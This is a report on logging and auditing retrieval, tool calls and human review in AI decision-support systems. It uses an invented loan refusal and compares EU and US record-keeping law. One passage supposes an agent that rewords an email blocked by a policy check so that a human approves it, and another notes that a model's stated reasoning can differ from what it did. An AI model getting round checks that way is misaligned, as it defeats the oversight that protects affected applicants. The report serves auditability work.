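# Recording and auditing retrieval, tool calls and human hand-offs in AI decision systems

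## The three steps between a question and a decision

A decision-support system is software that produces a recommendation to help a person or organisation decide whether to lend to someone, insure them, treat them, hire them or pay them a benefit. Many of these systems now contain a large language model, an AI that reads and writes text. Banks, for example, let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

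A language model in this role often uses more than the case file. Software fetches documents for it, other programs do calculations at its request, and a human may review its recommendation before it affects the person concerned. Any of these steps can go wrong while the final answer still looks reasonable. Anyone who later disputes the decision will need to know what happened at each step, and can find out only if someone arranged beforehand to record it.

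### From the case file to the reviewer

A run starts when the organisation's software sends the model the case, along with standing instructions about the task.

Retrieval is a search that fetches documents or data and gives them to the model before it answers, usually as passages rather than whole documents. Answering with retrieved material is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is common enough in companies and public bodies that the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025), the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, issued 18 pages of guidance on it. IAPP's *LLMs with retrieval augmented generation*, an article published by an association of privacy professionals, explains that retrieval does not change the model. A bank can therefore change the lending rules its assistant applies by replacing one document, and a record of the model's version number will not show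 the change.

A tool call is a request by the model that other software do something, such as query a database, work out a sum or send a letter. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the exchange as a loop:

1. The organisation's application sends the model the case and a list of available tools, with the inputs each one accepts.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, and stops.
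3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the result back, together with everything exchanged so far.
5. The model either requests another tool or writes its answer.

The model requests tool calls, and other software runs them. The model receives only the tool's description and result, not its code. If a calculator is given the wrong income, its result will be wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, and the organisation learns what ran from the provider's response. In some systems retrieval is also a tool call, and the model decides when to search and what to search for.

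Once the loop ends, the model writes its recommendation. In the hand-off, the system passes the recommendation, or a question, to a reviewer, who confirms, changes or rejects it. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.

### A loan refusal

This example and its figures are invented. A person with €1,080 of monthly debt payments applies to a bank for a loan. Version 15 of the bank's lending policy, in force on the day of the application, limits debt payments to 43% of monthly income. The limit in version 14 was 40%. The bank's assistant searches the policy store and retrieves version 14. It then calls a calculator to work out the applicant's debt ratio, but enters a monthly income of €2,400 instead of the correct €2,600. The calculator divides €1,080 by €2,400 and returns 45%. The assistant recommends refusal, and a reviewer confirms it in 41 seconds. The bank stores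 the final answer, "refuse, debt ratio too high".

If the applicant complains, the bank's complaints officer can learn little from the stored answer, because it contains no limit, income or ratio. The bank would hold the same words about an applicant with twice the debts, or about one whose file a reviewer had studied for an hour. The refusal involved two mistakes, but nobody can detect either of them from the stored answer or work out whether they changed the outcome.

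The officer might ask the assistant to explain its decision. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of language models that trade securities, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank this kind of evidence lowest. They class it as "management representation", the auditor's term for what the audited party says about itself, because a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its action. Running the case again may not reproduce the decision either. Ren and colleagues report that such agents do not reliably repeat their decisions on identical inputs, and that vendors update hosted models, so the model may have changed since the original decision. Their test is whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision from the records alone, including its inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and any human intervention. None of the trading studies they reviewed recorded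 everything needed to pass it. Lending assistants may do better or worse, but the same test applies to them.

### What each step's record can answer

The retrieval record shows what the system could draw on. For the loan, that includes which version of the policy the assistant had. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, separates what influenced an outcome from what supported it. An outdated policy can make a model more likely to refuse a loan without giving the bank a valid ground for refusing. Even when the record is complete, somebody therefore has to check that each retrieved passage was in force and supports the conclusion.

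The tool-call record shows what the system computed or did, but its usefulness depends on its level of detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper describes this action as covered but not recoverable. In the loan case, an entry reading "calculator called, no error" would be true but useless, because the calculator made no error. The mistake is in the €2,400 input, and an auditor can find it only if the record includes the inputs and a reliable income figure exists to compare them with.

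An auditor uses the hand-off record to determine whether a person made the decision. A click on "confirm" shows that a reviewer was present, but not what the reviewer saw or did in those 41 seconds. Earlier attempts matter too. Nian and colleagues imagine a policy check that blocks an agent's email; the agent rewrites the email, and a human approves the second version. If the record holds only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or one that the agent reworded to get past the check.

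### Logs, spans, traces and audit trails

Software engineers already record much of this, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The definitions below follow the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open tools for collecting such data.

A log is a time-stamped list of events that software writes automatically. A typical line gives the time, an identifier and a short message, such as "web page request started". A line may not be linked to a particular request, and one reading "calculator returned 45%" is little help if nobody can connect it to an applicant.

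A span is the record of one step, with its name, its start and end, and details called attributes. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one run, joined by a shared identifier. The loan refusal would form one trace, with a root span covering the whole run from application to recommendation and spans beneath it for the policy search and the calculator. Whether the trace also has a span for the reviewer depends on how the bank built the system. If the reviewer works in separate case-management software, the trace may stop at the recommendation.

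An audit trail is a record kept so that an outsider can later establish what happened and who was responsible. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects four official definitions. The weakest requires only a record of who accessed a system and what they did there, while the most demanding requires a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events leading to a result. The bank meets the weakest definition as soon as it stores the reviewer's login and the click on "confirm", but to meet the most demanding one it has to show that its records are sufficient to reconstruct and examine those events. For some systems, the law also requires records.

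Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add human decisions to the record. Their audit trail links technical facts, such as which model and settings were live, to approvals and waivers and the people who gave them, in a form that reveals later tampering. Their example is a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was serving that customer, which prompt template was active, how far the rollout had gone and who had approved it. They write that in many current deployments these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

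Their trail records a model's training, approval, deployment and later changes. The loan case needs this record too, since someone had to decide which policy documents the assistant would search. But Nian and colleagues point out that a model's history does not contain the tool calls, retries and approvals of a single run. A bank with only that history can show that it approved the assistant properly but may still be unable to explain this refusal.

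### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it exists when an auditor can establish whether the system followed policy and, if not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to establish this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

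The distinction matters because the bank can order an audit of the loan refusal at any time but cannot make the refusal auditable afterwards. If the system never recorded the policy version, the auditor cannot tell whether the assistant applied the policy in force. Nian and colleagues classify this result as undecidable from the record, separate from "comply" and "violate". They also prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and no relevant step in the record contains that field, then nobody can decide from the record whether the rule was followed, however many other events the system logged.

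The paper lists five conditions for a defensible audit verdict. The record must let an auditor recover the actions and their context, check the policy, and trace the chain of responsibility, and it must have protection against undetected changes. The proposition and the metrics built on these conditions cover only rules that a machine can check, such as "Debt payments must not exceed 43% of income." They do not cover rules such as "The reviewer must give the case genuine consideration," because no field in a record can mechanically settle whether the reviewer did so.

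Their main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is close to true by definition, since they define accountability as something an auditor achieves from the evidence. Whether real systems can meet all five conditions at once is a harder question, and they offer little evidence on it. They tested separate mechanisms, using tools they had developed themselves, and say they have not shown a complete audit on a single deployed system. Their definition of accountability is also narrow. Ojewale and colleagues also require a body that can question the people responsible, and the possibility of consequences. Without these, a bank would not be accountable under their definition even if it kept perfect records of every refusal.

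### Why engineering monitoring falls short

Software traces are the right raw material for an audit trail, but an organisation that already collects them may still lack one. Engineers use traces to find and fix faults, so they reasonably limit the data they keep, which can make the traces useless as evidence about one person.

The largest saving comes from sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that if most requests succeed, a small share of them represents the rest, and that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less can describe the other 99% very accurately. That is true for an engineer monitoring response times, but if an applicant is refused and the request falls outside the sample, no trace of that decision is kept.

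Default settings vary in how much data they discard. AWS X-Ray, Amazon's cloud tracing service, records the first request each second and 5% of any others. It would therefore record nearly everything from an application that handles one case every few minutes, but only about two requests a second from one that handles 20. X-Ray also limits each document describing a service's work to 64 kB, which a long prompt containing many policy passages could exceed.

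Turning sampling off does not fully solve the problem. AWS's *Sampling rules* advises against recording 100% of requests because traces are "not intended to be used for auditing or forensic analysis". By default, X-Ray sends its data over UDP, which does not confirm delivery, so a trace can be lost without anyone noticing. However, AWS's general documentation for X-Ray suggests tracing every request that handles users or transactions, which would include a loan application. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a bank traces every application for its engineers and keeps its audit evidence somewhere else.

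Tracing tools also delete traces after a set period. X-Ray keeps them for 30 days. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists 15 or 30 days for indexed spans in the company's monitoring product, depending on the customer's plan, although traces that somebody has viewed stay for as long as the account exists. LangSmith, a tracing tool for language-model applications, keeps new traces for 14 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* (2026). If an applicant complained six weeks after a refusal, the trace would already be deleted under all of these defaults, unless somebody had viewed it in Datadog.

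Even a trace that survives may be hard for an outside reader to use. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that tools that show every event still leave reviewers to work out which events mattered for a given conclusion. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark that shows how hard this is. In failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

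A bank can build on its existing tracing tools rather than create a second recording system from nothing. OpenTelemetry lists regulation that prohibits dropping data as a reason not to sample. LangSmith's customers can extend retention to 400 days, copy chosen traces into datasets that do not expire or, on the larger plans, export traces in bulk to their own storage. They have to do so before the retention period runs out, because LangChain cannot restore a deleted trace.

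## What the law requires to be recorded

The main European rule on AI logs sets a minimum retention period of six months, whereas tracing tools delete data after 14 to 30 days by default. The rule does not apply yet, and it lets the companies that build the systems decide what most logs contain. Other laws require lenders to explain refusals, which they cannot do truthfully without records. Health care and finance also have record-keeping rules that long predate language models.

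### What a high-risk system must log

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, while Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system is not high-risk simply because it is used in an Annex III field. For example, according to the law firm Cooley, a provider can classify a system built for a narrow procedural task as not high-risk, but must still register it. A loan assistant would be unlikely to qualify for that exemption because it assesses a person's creditworthiness, which is a listed use.

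The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that buys its loan assistant is a deployer, while a bank that builds one for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that each organisation has to decide for itself which role it has and whether a workflow is high-risk.

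Article 12 obliges the provider to build logging in. In the European Commission's edition of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after release;
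- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

All three concern the system's behaviour over time, and none covers explaining a single decision to the person affected. A bank could log enough to notice that refusals had doubled in a month and still have no record of which policy version the assistant retrieved for a particular applicant.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) observes that the Act's record-keeping articles never mention agents or define traceability, which the logs are supposed to provide. The paper also specifies an experiment to test whether the record a provider would file shows which steps determined a decision. Nobody has run it, because the researchers had no live regulated system to run it on.

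Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, gets a concrete list. Article 12(3) requires logs of these systems to contain at least four items, which correspond closely to the steps of a loan assistant's run:

- the start and end of each use, which in a trace would be the times of the root span;
- the reference database against which the system checked its input, which corresponds to retrieval;
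- the input data that led to a match, which corresponds to the inputs of a tool call;
- the people who verified the result, which corresponds to the hand-off.

Even this list has gaps. It requires inputs to be recorded only for searches that found a match. The log must name the database but need not record its state that day, so an equivalent log for a lending system could read "policy store" without showing that the assistant had retrieved version 14. The log must also identify the people who verified a match, but it need not record what they saw or how long they took. The law gives no such list for credit, hiring, insurance and benefits systems, so their providers have to derive one from the three purposes.

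The Act treats human oversight separately. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign that work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. *Agentic process evidence* stresses that keeping a log does not fulfil the oversight duty. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence of oversight if nobody can tell from it how the logged events bear on the question at issue. An entry reading "confirmed, 41 seconds", for example, might satisfy Article 12 but would be poor evidence of oversight. The paper considers Article 14 the stronger legal basis for requiring a meaningful record.

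### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Both duties cover only logs that the AI system generates automatically and that are under the organisation's control. A bank whose supplier hosts the assistant may therefore hold very little, and whether it can get the rest depends on its contract with the supplier. The bank could also argue that Article 26 does not cover a reviewer's click in separate software, because the AI system did not generate that record. The article requires a deployer to keep what the system logs, but not to add fields that the provider left out.

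Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, so the retention period may come from that law. Their duty to monitor the system also counts as fulfilled if they follow their sector's governance rules.

Six months is a short time to keep records of a loan decision, because an applicant might learn of an error only a year later, when another lender asks about the refusal. A regulator could cite the phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" to find that six months was too little, but the phrase gives the bank no figure to plan with. Article 18 of the Act requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for much longer, ten years. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the recital behind these rules, which lists what that documentation should cover, including the system's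 algorithms, data, testing and known limitations. Eight years after release, a provider could therefore still have to show how its assistant was supposed to work, even if it had long since deleted every record of what the assistant did.

According to an IAPP article on deployers, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

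Beyond the standing duties, Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs the provider controls when the authority makes a reasoned request. A 2026 amendment adds Article 75a, which lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, order an operator to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This power covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model made by the same developer or another company in its group. Cooley notes that national authorities keep primary responsibility for financial institutions, so a bank's own supervisor is more likely to contact it than the AI Office is.

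### When the duties start

None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new dates, but an older copy of Article 19 on the same site gives 2 August 2026, so it is worth checking the date in any saved or translated text.

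Many systems will be exempt for longer, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its loan assistant in November 2027 could run it for years without having to comply with Articles 12 or 26. It is unclear which changes to such an assistant would count as significant. Updating the lending policy from version 14 to version 15 probably would not, but replacing the language model might.

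Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley's summary applies this deadline to all such systems, but the sentence that sets it is in the paragraph on systems that were already in use. A benefits agency that buys a new system in 2028 would therefore be unwise to rely on the later date.

### The unfinished technical standards

The lack of standards was the main reason for the delay. According to Cooley, companies and member states complained that without standards, nobody could say how to demonstrate conformity. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Two draft standards deal with logging.

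ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The German standards body's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN), already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German version as a final draft.

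Its European counterpart is CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft). It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers would have six months before the first deadline. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one connects it to the Act and creates the presumption of conformity.

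VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrical engineering association's summary of the drafts, describes the requirements in the international text at the end of 2025. Systems would log during routine operation, when automated monitoring detects something, and when people intervene. Entries would include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Much of the required detail concerns errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and escalation. Little in such a log would flag the loan refusal, because no component failed.

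The European draft defines traceability, which the Act does not. For the purposes of Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank's assistant could pass that test on the day of the refusal, despite using an outdated policy and a wrong income, because it was the approved version and was doing the job the bank bought it for.

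Other parts of the draft are more demanding. An event can include an expected change that does not happen, so a provider could log a check that the assistant should have run but did not. The provider must also set a level of traceability according to the potential harm. If that harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. But each provider makes this assessment itself, so providers could set different levels for similar systems.

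A companion standard will cover human oversight. DIN published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October.

### Is the general wording a strength or a failing?

Legislators had good reasons to avoid a detailed list of what to record. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before assistants that search documents and call tools were common. A list written then would probably have resembled the one for biometric identification, fitting a face-matching system well but omitting prompts, retrieved passages and tool inputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the Act as prescribing outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, while leaving the architecture open. This flexibility matters when several agents from different companies share a task, because an investigator would have to connect logs from separate components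 with separate clocks, and no legislator could have specified in advance how to do that. VDE notes that the draft international standard also imposes no fixed data format, for similar reasons.

The objection is that providers have to guess what to log, and can guess in their own favour. Detailed logs cost money and can become evidence against the company that keeps them. If the bank's supplier decides that policy versions are not "relevant" to any of the three purposes, the bank may discover this only after a complaint. The EU postponed the deadline by 16 months partly because companies had no finished benchmark, which is evidence that the general wording was hard to apply. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the logging and retention rules for deployers, but sets no deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act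 Implementation Timeline* lists dates in August and September 2027 for guidance on classifying high-risk systems and on monitoring them after release, only months before the duties start.

The case for flexibility is much stronger for a log's form than for its contents. A rule could leave formats and architecture open and still require logs to record the version of each document used, the inputs to each calculation and the reviewer's identity. The OWASP AI Security Verification Standard, a voluntary checklist from a software security organisation, comes close to this. *Agentic process evidence* quotes it as calling for logs of security-critical actions that capture the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. The standard does not specify how to build the system that produces these logs.

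### Duties to explain a decision

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not give the refused applicant access to the logs, but the applicant can demand an explanation under several other rules, some of which already apply.

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must provide this information. The right is aimed at decisions without real human involvement, so the bank and the applicant might first argue about whether the reviewer's confirmation counts as real involvement.

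The EU's Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it has to submit them to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

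The words "actually applied" make records necessary. The bank could describe its lending policy in general terms from memory, but only a record of the run would show which version the assistant had used. An explanation of the kind the court suggested would also expose the mistake. The applicant earns €2,600 a month and would have needed €2,700 to pass under version 14, but about €2,512 was enough under version 15.

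The AI Act also lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on the output of an Annex III system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the loan, that would mean the recommendation, the reviewer's part in the outcome, and the limit and ratio behind the refusal. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if a human was involved in the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

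Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, but those parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today could expect the bank to argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. There is no obvious answer to that argument in the text. However, it gives lenders little protection, because the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to an explanation and human review when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Member states had to apply that directive from 20 November 2026.

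Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 sets a period for keeping the underlying records, and data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep them. The wider reform package that produced the Omnibus would also amend the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that those amendments were still under negotiation.

US credit law is more concrete. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant how to obtain them. It is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. "Debt ratio too high" might well pass this test, because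 the bank did consider the ratio, even though the applicant could not tell from the notice that the bank had used the wrong income.

Records kept under the retention rule are more likely to reveal it. A lender must keep the application, other recorded information it used in evaluating the application, and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or usually 12 months for business credit. It must keep them longer if it learns that an authority is investigating. If a lender decides mechanically, using only the items entered into a computer system, the commentary allows it to keep just those items. For the loan in the example, these would include the €2,400. It is less clear whether a retrieved policy passage counts as information "used in evaluating" an application, although the ordinary meaning of the words would cover it.

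Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but they did not change these points. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes: the rule removes liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders. NCLC, a consumer law centre, gives the same list. Regulation B also governs how lenders communicate refusals, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, and none of the three changes concerns that part. The amendments do weaken one federal reason for keeping records that let an auditor compare outcomes across thousands of applicants.

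### Rules for particular sectors

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. The rule covers an assistant opening a patient's file, but not its retrieval of an outdated treatment guideline from a store that contains no patient data. HIPAA also requires these organisations to keep certain compliance documentation for six years. Practitioners disagree about whether this includes ordinary activity logs, and many keep them for six years to be safe.

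US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, have detailed recordkeeping rules that are awkward to apply to AI. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, a firm must record each customer order and keep those records, along with communications relating to its business, for three years. The firm must therefore record an order that an agent places through a tool call, and keep an AI-drafted email to a customer as it would any other communication. The dispute is over whether it must also keep prompts, unsent drafts and messages between agents. Firms can argue that a query to software is closer to a calculation than to a communication, and that keeping every intermediate step would give supervisors more data than they could review. But the requirement to keep communications extends to internal ones, including memos, and an instruction from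 one agent to another may serve the same purpose as an internal memo. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, said in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI, but this does little to settle which intermediate outputs are records.

Bank supervisors have mostly asked for records about models rather than records of individual decisions. In guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document each one well enough for an outsider to understand how it works and what its limits are. They did not list events to log for each decision. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank needs to check which version was in force when it made a decision.

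Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective from 1 May 2027. The guideline expressly covers AI and machine learning. OSFI expects federally regulated institutions to keep an inventory of their models, document each model throughout its life and monitor its performance.

### The duties compared with the three steps

In the table, "explicit" means a rule names the item or a category that plainly includes it. "Implied" means an organisation could hardly comply without the record, or the item falls within the rule on a reasonable reading. None of these rules expressly requires a record of which version of a policy was retrieved, what the reviewer saw on screen or how long the reviewer spent on the case.

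| Duty, who owes it and from when | Retrieval | Tool calls | Hand-off | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, remote biometric identification: provider builds the logging, provider and deployer keep the logs; 2 December 2027 | Explicit: database searched | Explicit: input that led to a match | Explicit: who verified the result | Six months |
| AI Act, other high-risk systems: same parties; 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in products | Implied | Implied | Implied, mainly through Article 14 | Six months |
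| AI Act, Article 86: deployer; 2 August 2026, but practical effect before December 2027 unclear | Implied | Implied | Implied | None |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): controller; in force | Implied | Implied | Implied: whether a person really decided | None |
| Regulation B: US lenders; in force | Implied | Explicit for applicant data used; implied for results | Not demanded | 25 months; usually 12 for business credit |
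| HIPAA Security Rule: US health bodies and contractors; in force | Explicit for activity in systems with patient data; otherwise not demanded | Explicit for activity in systems with patient data; otherwise not demanded | Not demanded as such | Six years for compliance documentation; disputed for logs |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4: US broker-dealers; in force | Not demanded as such | Explicit for orders; disputed for other calls | Explicit for business communications; otherwise not demanded | Three years for orders and communications |
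| Model-risk guidance: US banks (2011 text); Canadian institutions from 1 May 2027 | Not demanded for each decision | Not demanded for each decision | Not demanded for each decision | None for decision logs |

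## Deciding what to record, where, and how to link it

No law lists the fields that a lending assistant's log must contain, so the bank in the example has to choose them. Recording everything would be expensive and would leave the bank with a lot of personal data it doesn't need. It can keep the list shorter by starting with the questions an auditor is likely to ask about a refusal, then choosing the fields needed to answer them.

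### From questions to fields

Suppose one of the bank's rules is "No refusal without prior human approval." To check it, an auditor needs a field for nearly every word:

- "refusal": the outcome, and the time the bank sent it to the applicant;
- "approval": the reviewer's response, because opening a file is not the same as approving a refusal;
- "human": the account that responded, and whether a person or a program controls it;
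- "prior": the time of the response, to compare with the time of the refusal.

Both records also need the same case number, or the auditor cannot match an approval to its refusal.

Leaving out any one of these can make the check impossible. Nian and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that a rule is undecidable, written ⊥, if it requires a field that no relevant step's record contains, because a verdict depends on every required field being recoverable from at least one of the steps. If the bank's review software stores the response and the reviewer's name but no time, the auditor cannot apply the rule to any refusal, however many the bank has made.

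The proposition covers only fields that are missing from every record. A field can exist in the log's design and still be blank for one applicant, so the auditor has to check each case as well as the design. The definition of "undecidable" is also stricter than it needs to be. If the only approval on file came a day after the refusal letter, the bank broke the rule whoever approved it, even though the record does not show whether the approver was a person.

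A missing approval is harder to interpret, because either nobody approved the refusal or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run and treat it as an open problem. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. A start marker for a review with no matching end marker would at least suggest that the review was interrupted or a record was lost.

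### Five dimensions and how to measure them

Nian and colleagues call their five conditions for a defensible audit verdict "dimensions", and propose two measures for each.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant steps in the record; share of the needed fields recorded for those steps |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record, including retries and approvals; amount of activity missing |
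| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay before a violation can be established |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of steps with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures; time needed to verify the record |

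The measures come in pairs because a large gap may not show up in one number alone. A record that covers 90% of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

Three of the measures matter most when choosing fields:

- Action coverage is the number of relevant steps with at least one recorded field, divided by the number of relevant steps.
- Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that the record contains for each covered step, averaged over those steps.
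- Policy decidability is the number of rules the record can decide, divided by the number of rules.

Suppose the bank lists six relevant steps for the loan refusal and records them as follows.

| Step | Fields needed | Fields recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the case file | Case number, verified income, debts | All three | 1 |
| Search the policy store | Query, document, version, passage | Query, document | 0.5 |
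| Call the calculator | Tool name, time, inputs, result | Tool name, time | 0.5 |
| Write the recommendation | Outcome, reason | Both | 1 |
| Review | Response, reviewer, time | None | Not covered |
| Send the refusal | Text, time | Both | 1 |

Action coverage is 5/6, or 83%. Record fidelity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5, or 80%. Now suppose the bank has five rules:

1. A person must approve each refusal before the bank sends it.
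2. The assistant must use the policy version in force.
3. The calculator must receive the verified income.
4. The assistant must search the policy store in every case.
5. Each refusal must state a reason.

An auditor can decide only the last two from the record, so policy decidability is 2/5, or 40%. If the bank adds the policy version and the calculator's inputs, fidelity rises only to 90%, but decidability doubles to 80%. Those two fields would also reveal the two mistakes in the loan case.

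An auditor has to read coverage and fidelity together. If the bank stopped recording the calculator call, coverage would fall to 67%, but fidelity would rise from 80% to 87.5% because the average includes only recorded steps. A bank could also improve its scores by leaving awkward steps off the list of relevant ones, since it draws up the list itself. An auditor should therefore examine the list before the percentages. Nian and colleagues do not say what score is good enough, and they have no formal proof that five dimensions are sufficient.

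They also do not report these scores for any deployed system. Their evidence about existing software comes from an automated code scan of six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

The scan measured security, so it is only indirect evidence about audit records. A system with unchecked tool inputs is plausibly unlikely to produce trustworthy records of its actions, but a project could validate every input without logging anything, or the reverse. The scanner's findings are also not confirmed faults. When the researchers ran a later version of it on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of the six projects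 are research software, and none is a lending or benefits system.

A bank that buys its assistant can get more direct evidence by questioning the supplier. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" with one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing or separated from the output. In a sample card for their own software, they acknowledge that the tool does not cover chains of delegation and cannot recover missing logs.

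### Where to record

The bank can record a step in the assistant's own application, at a gateway that tool calls pass through, or in the system that receives the result. Each place gives a different view of the loan refusal.

| Recording point | Can capture | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's application | Instructions, retrieved passages, model replies, retries | Steps nobody programmed it to record; events inside the tool; review in other software |
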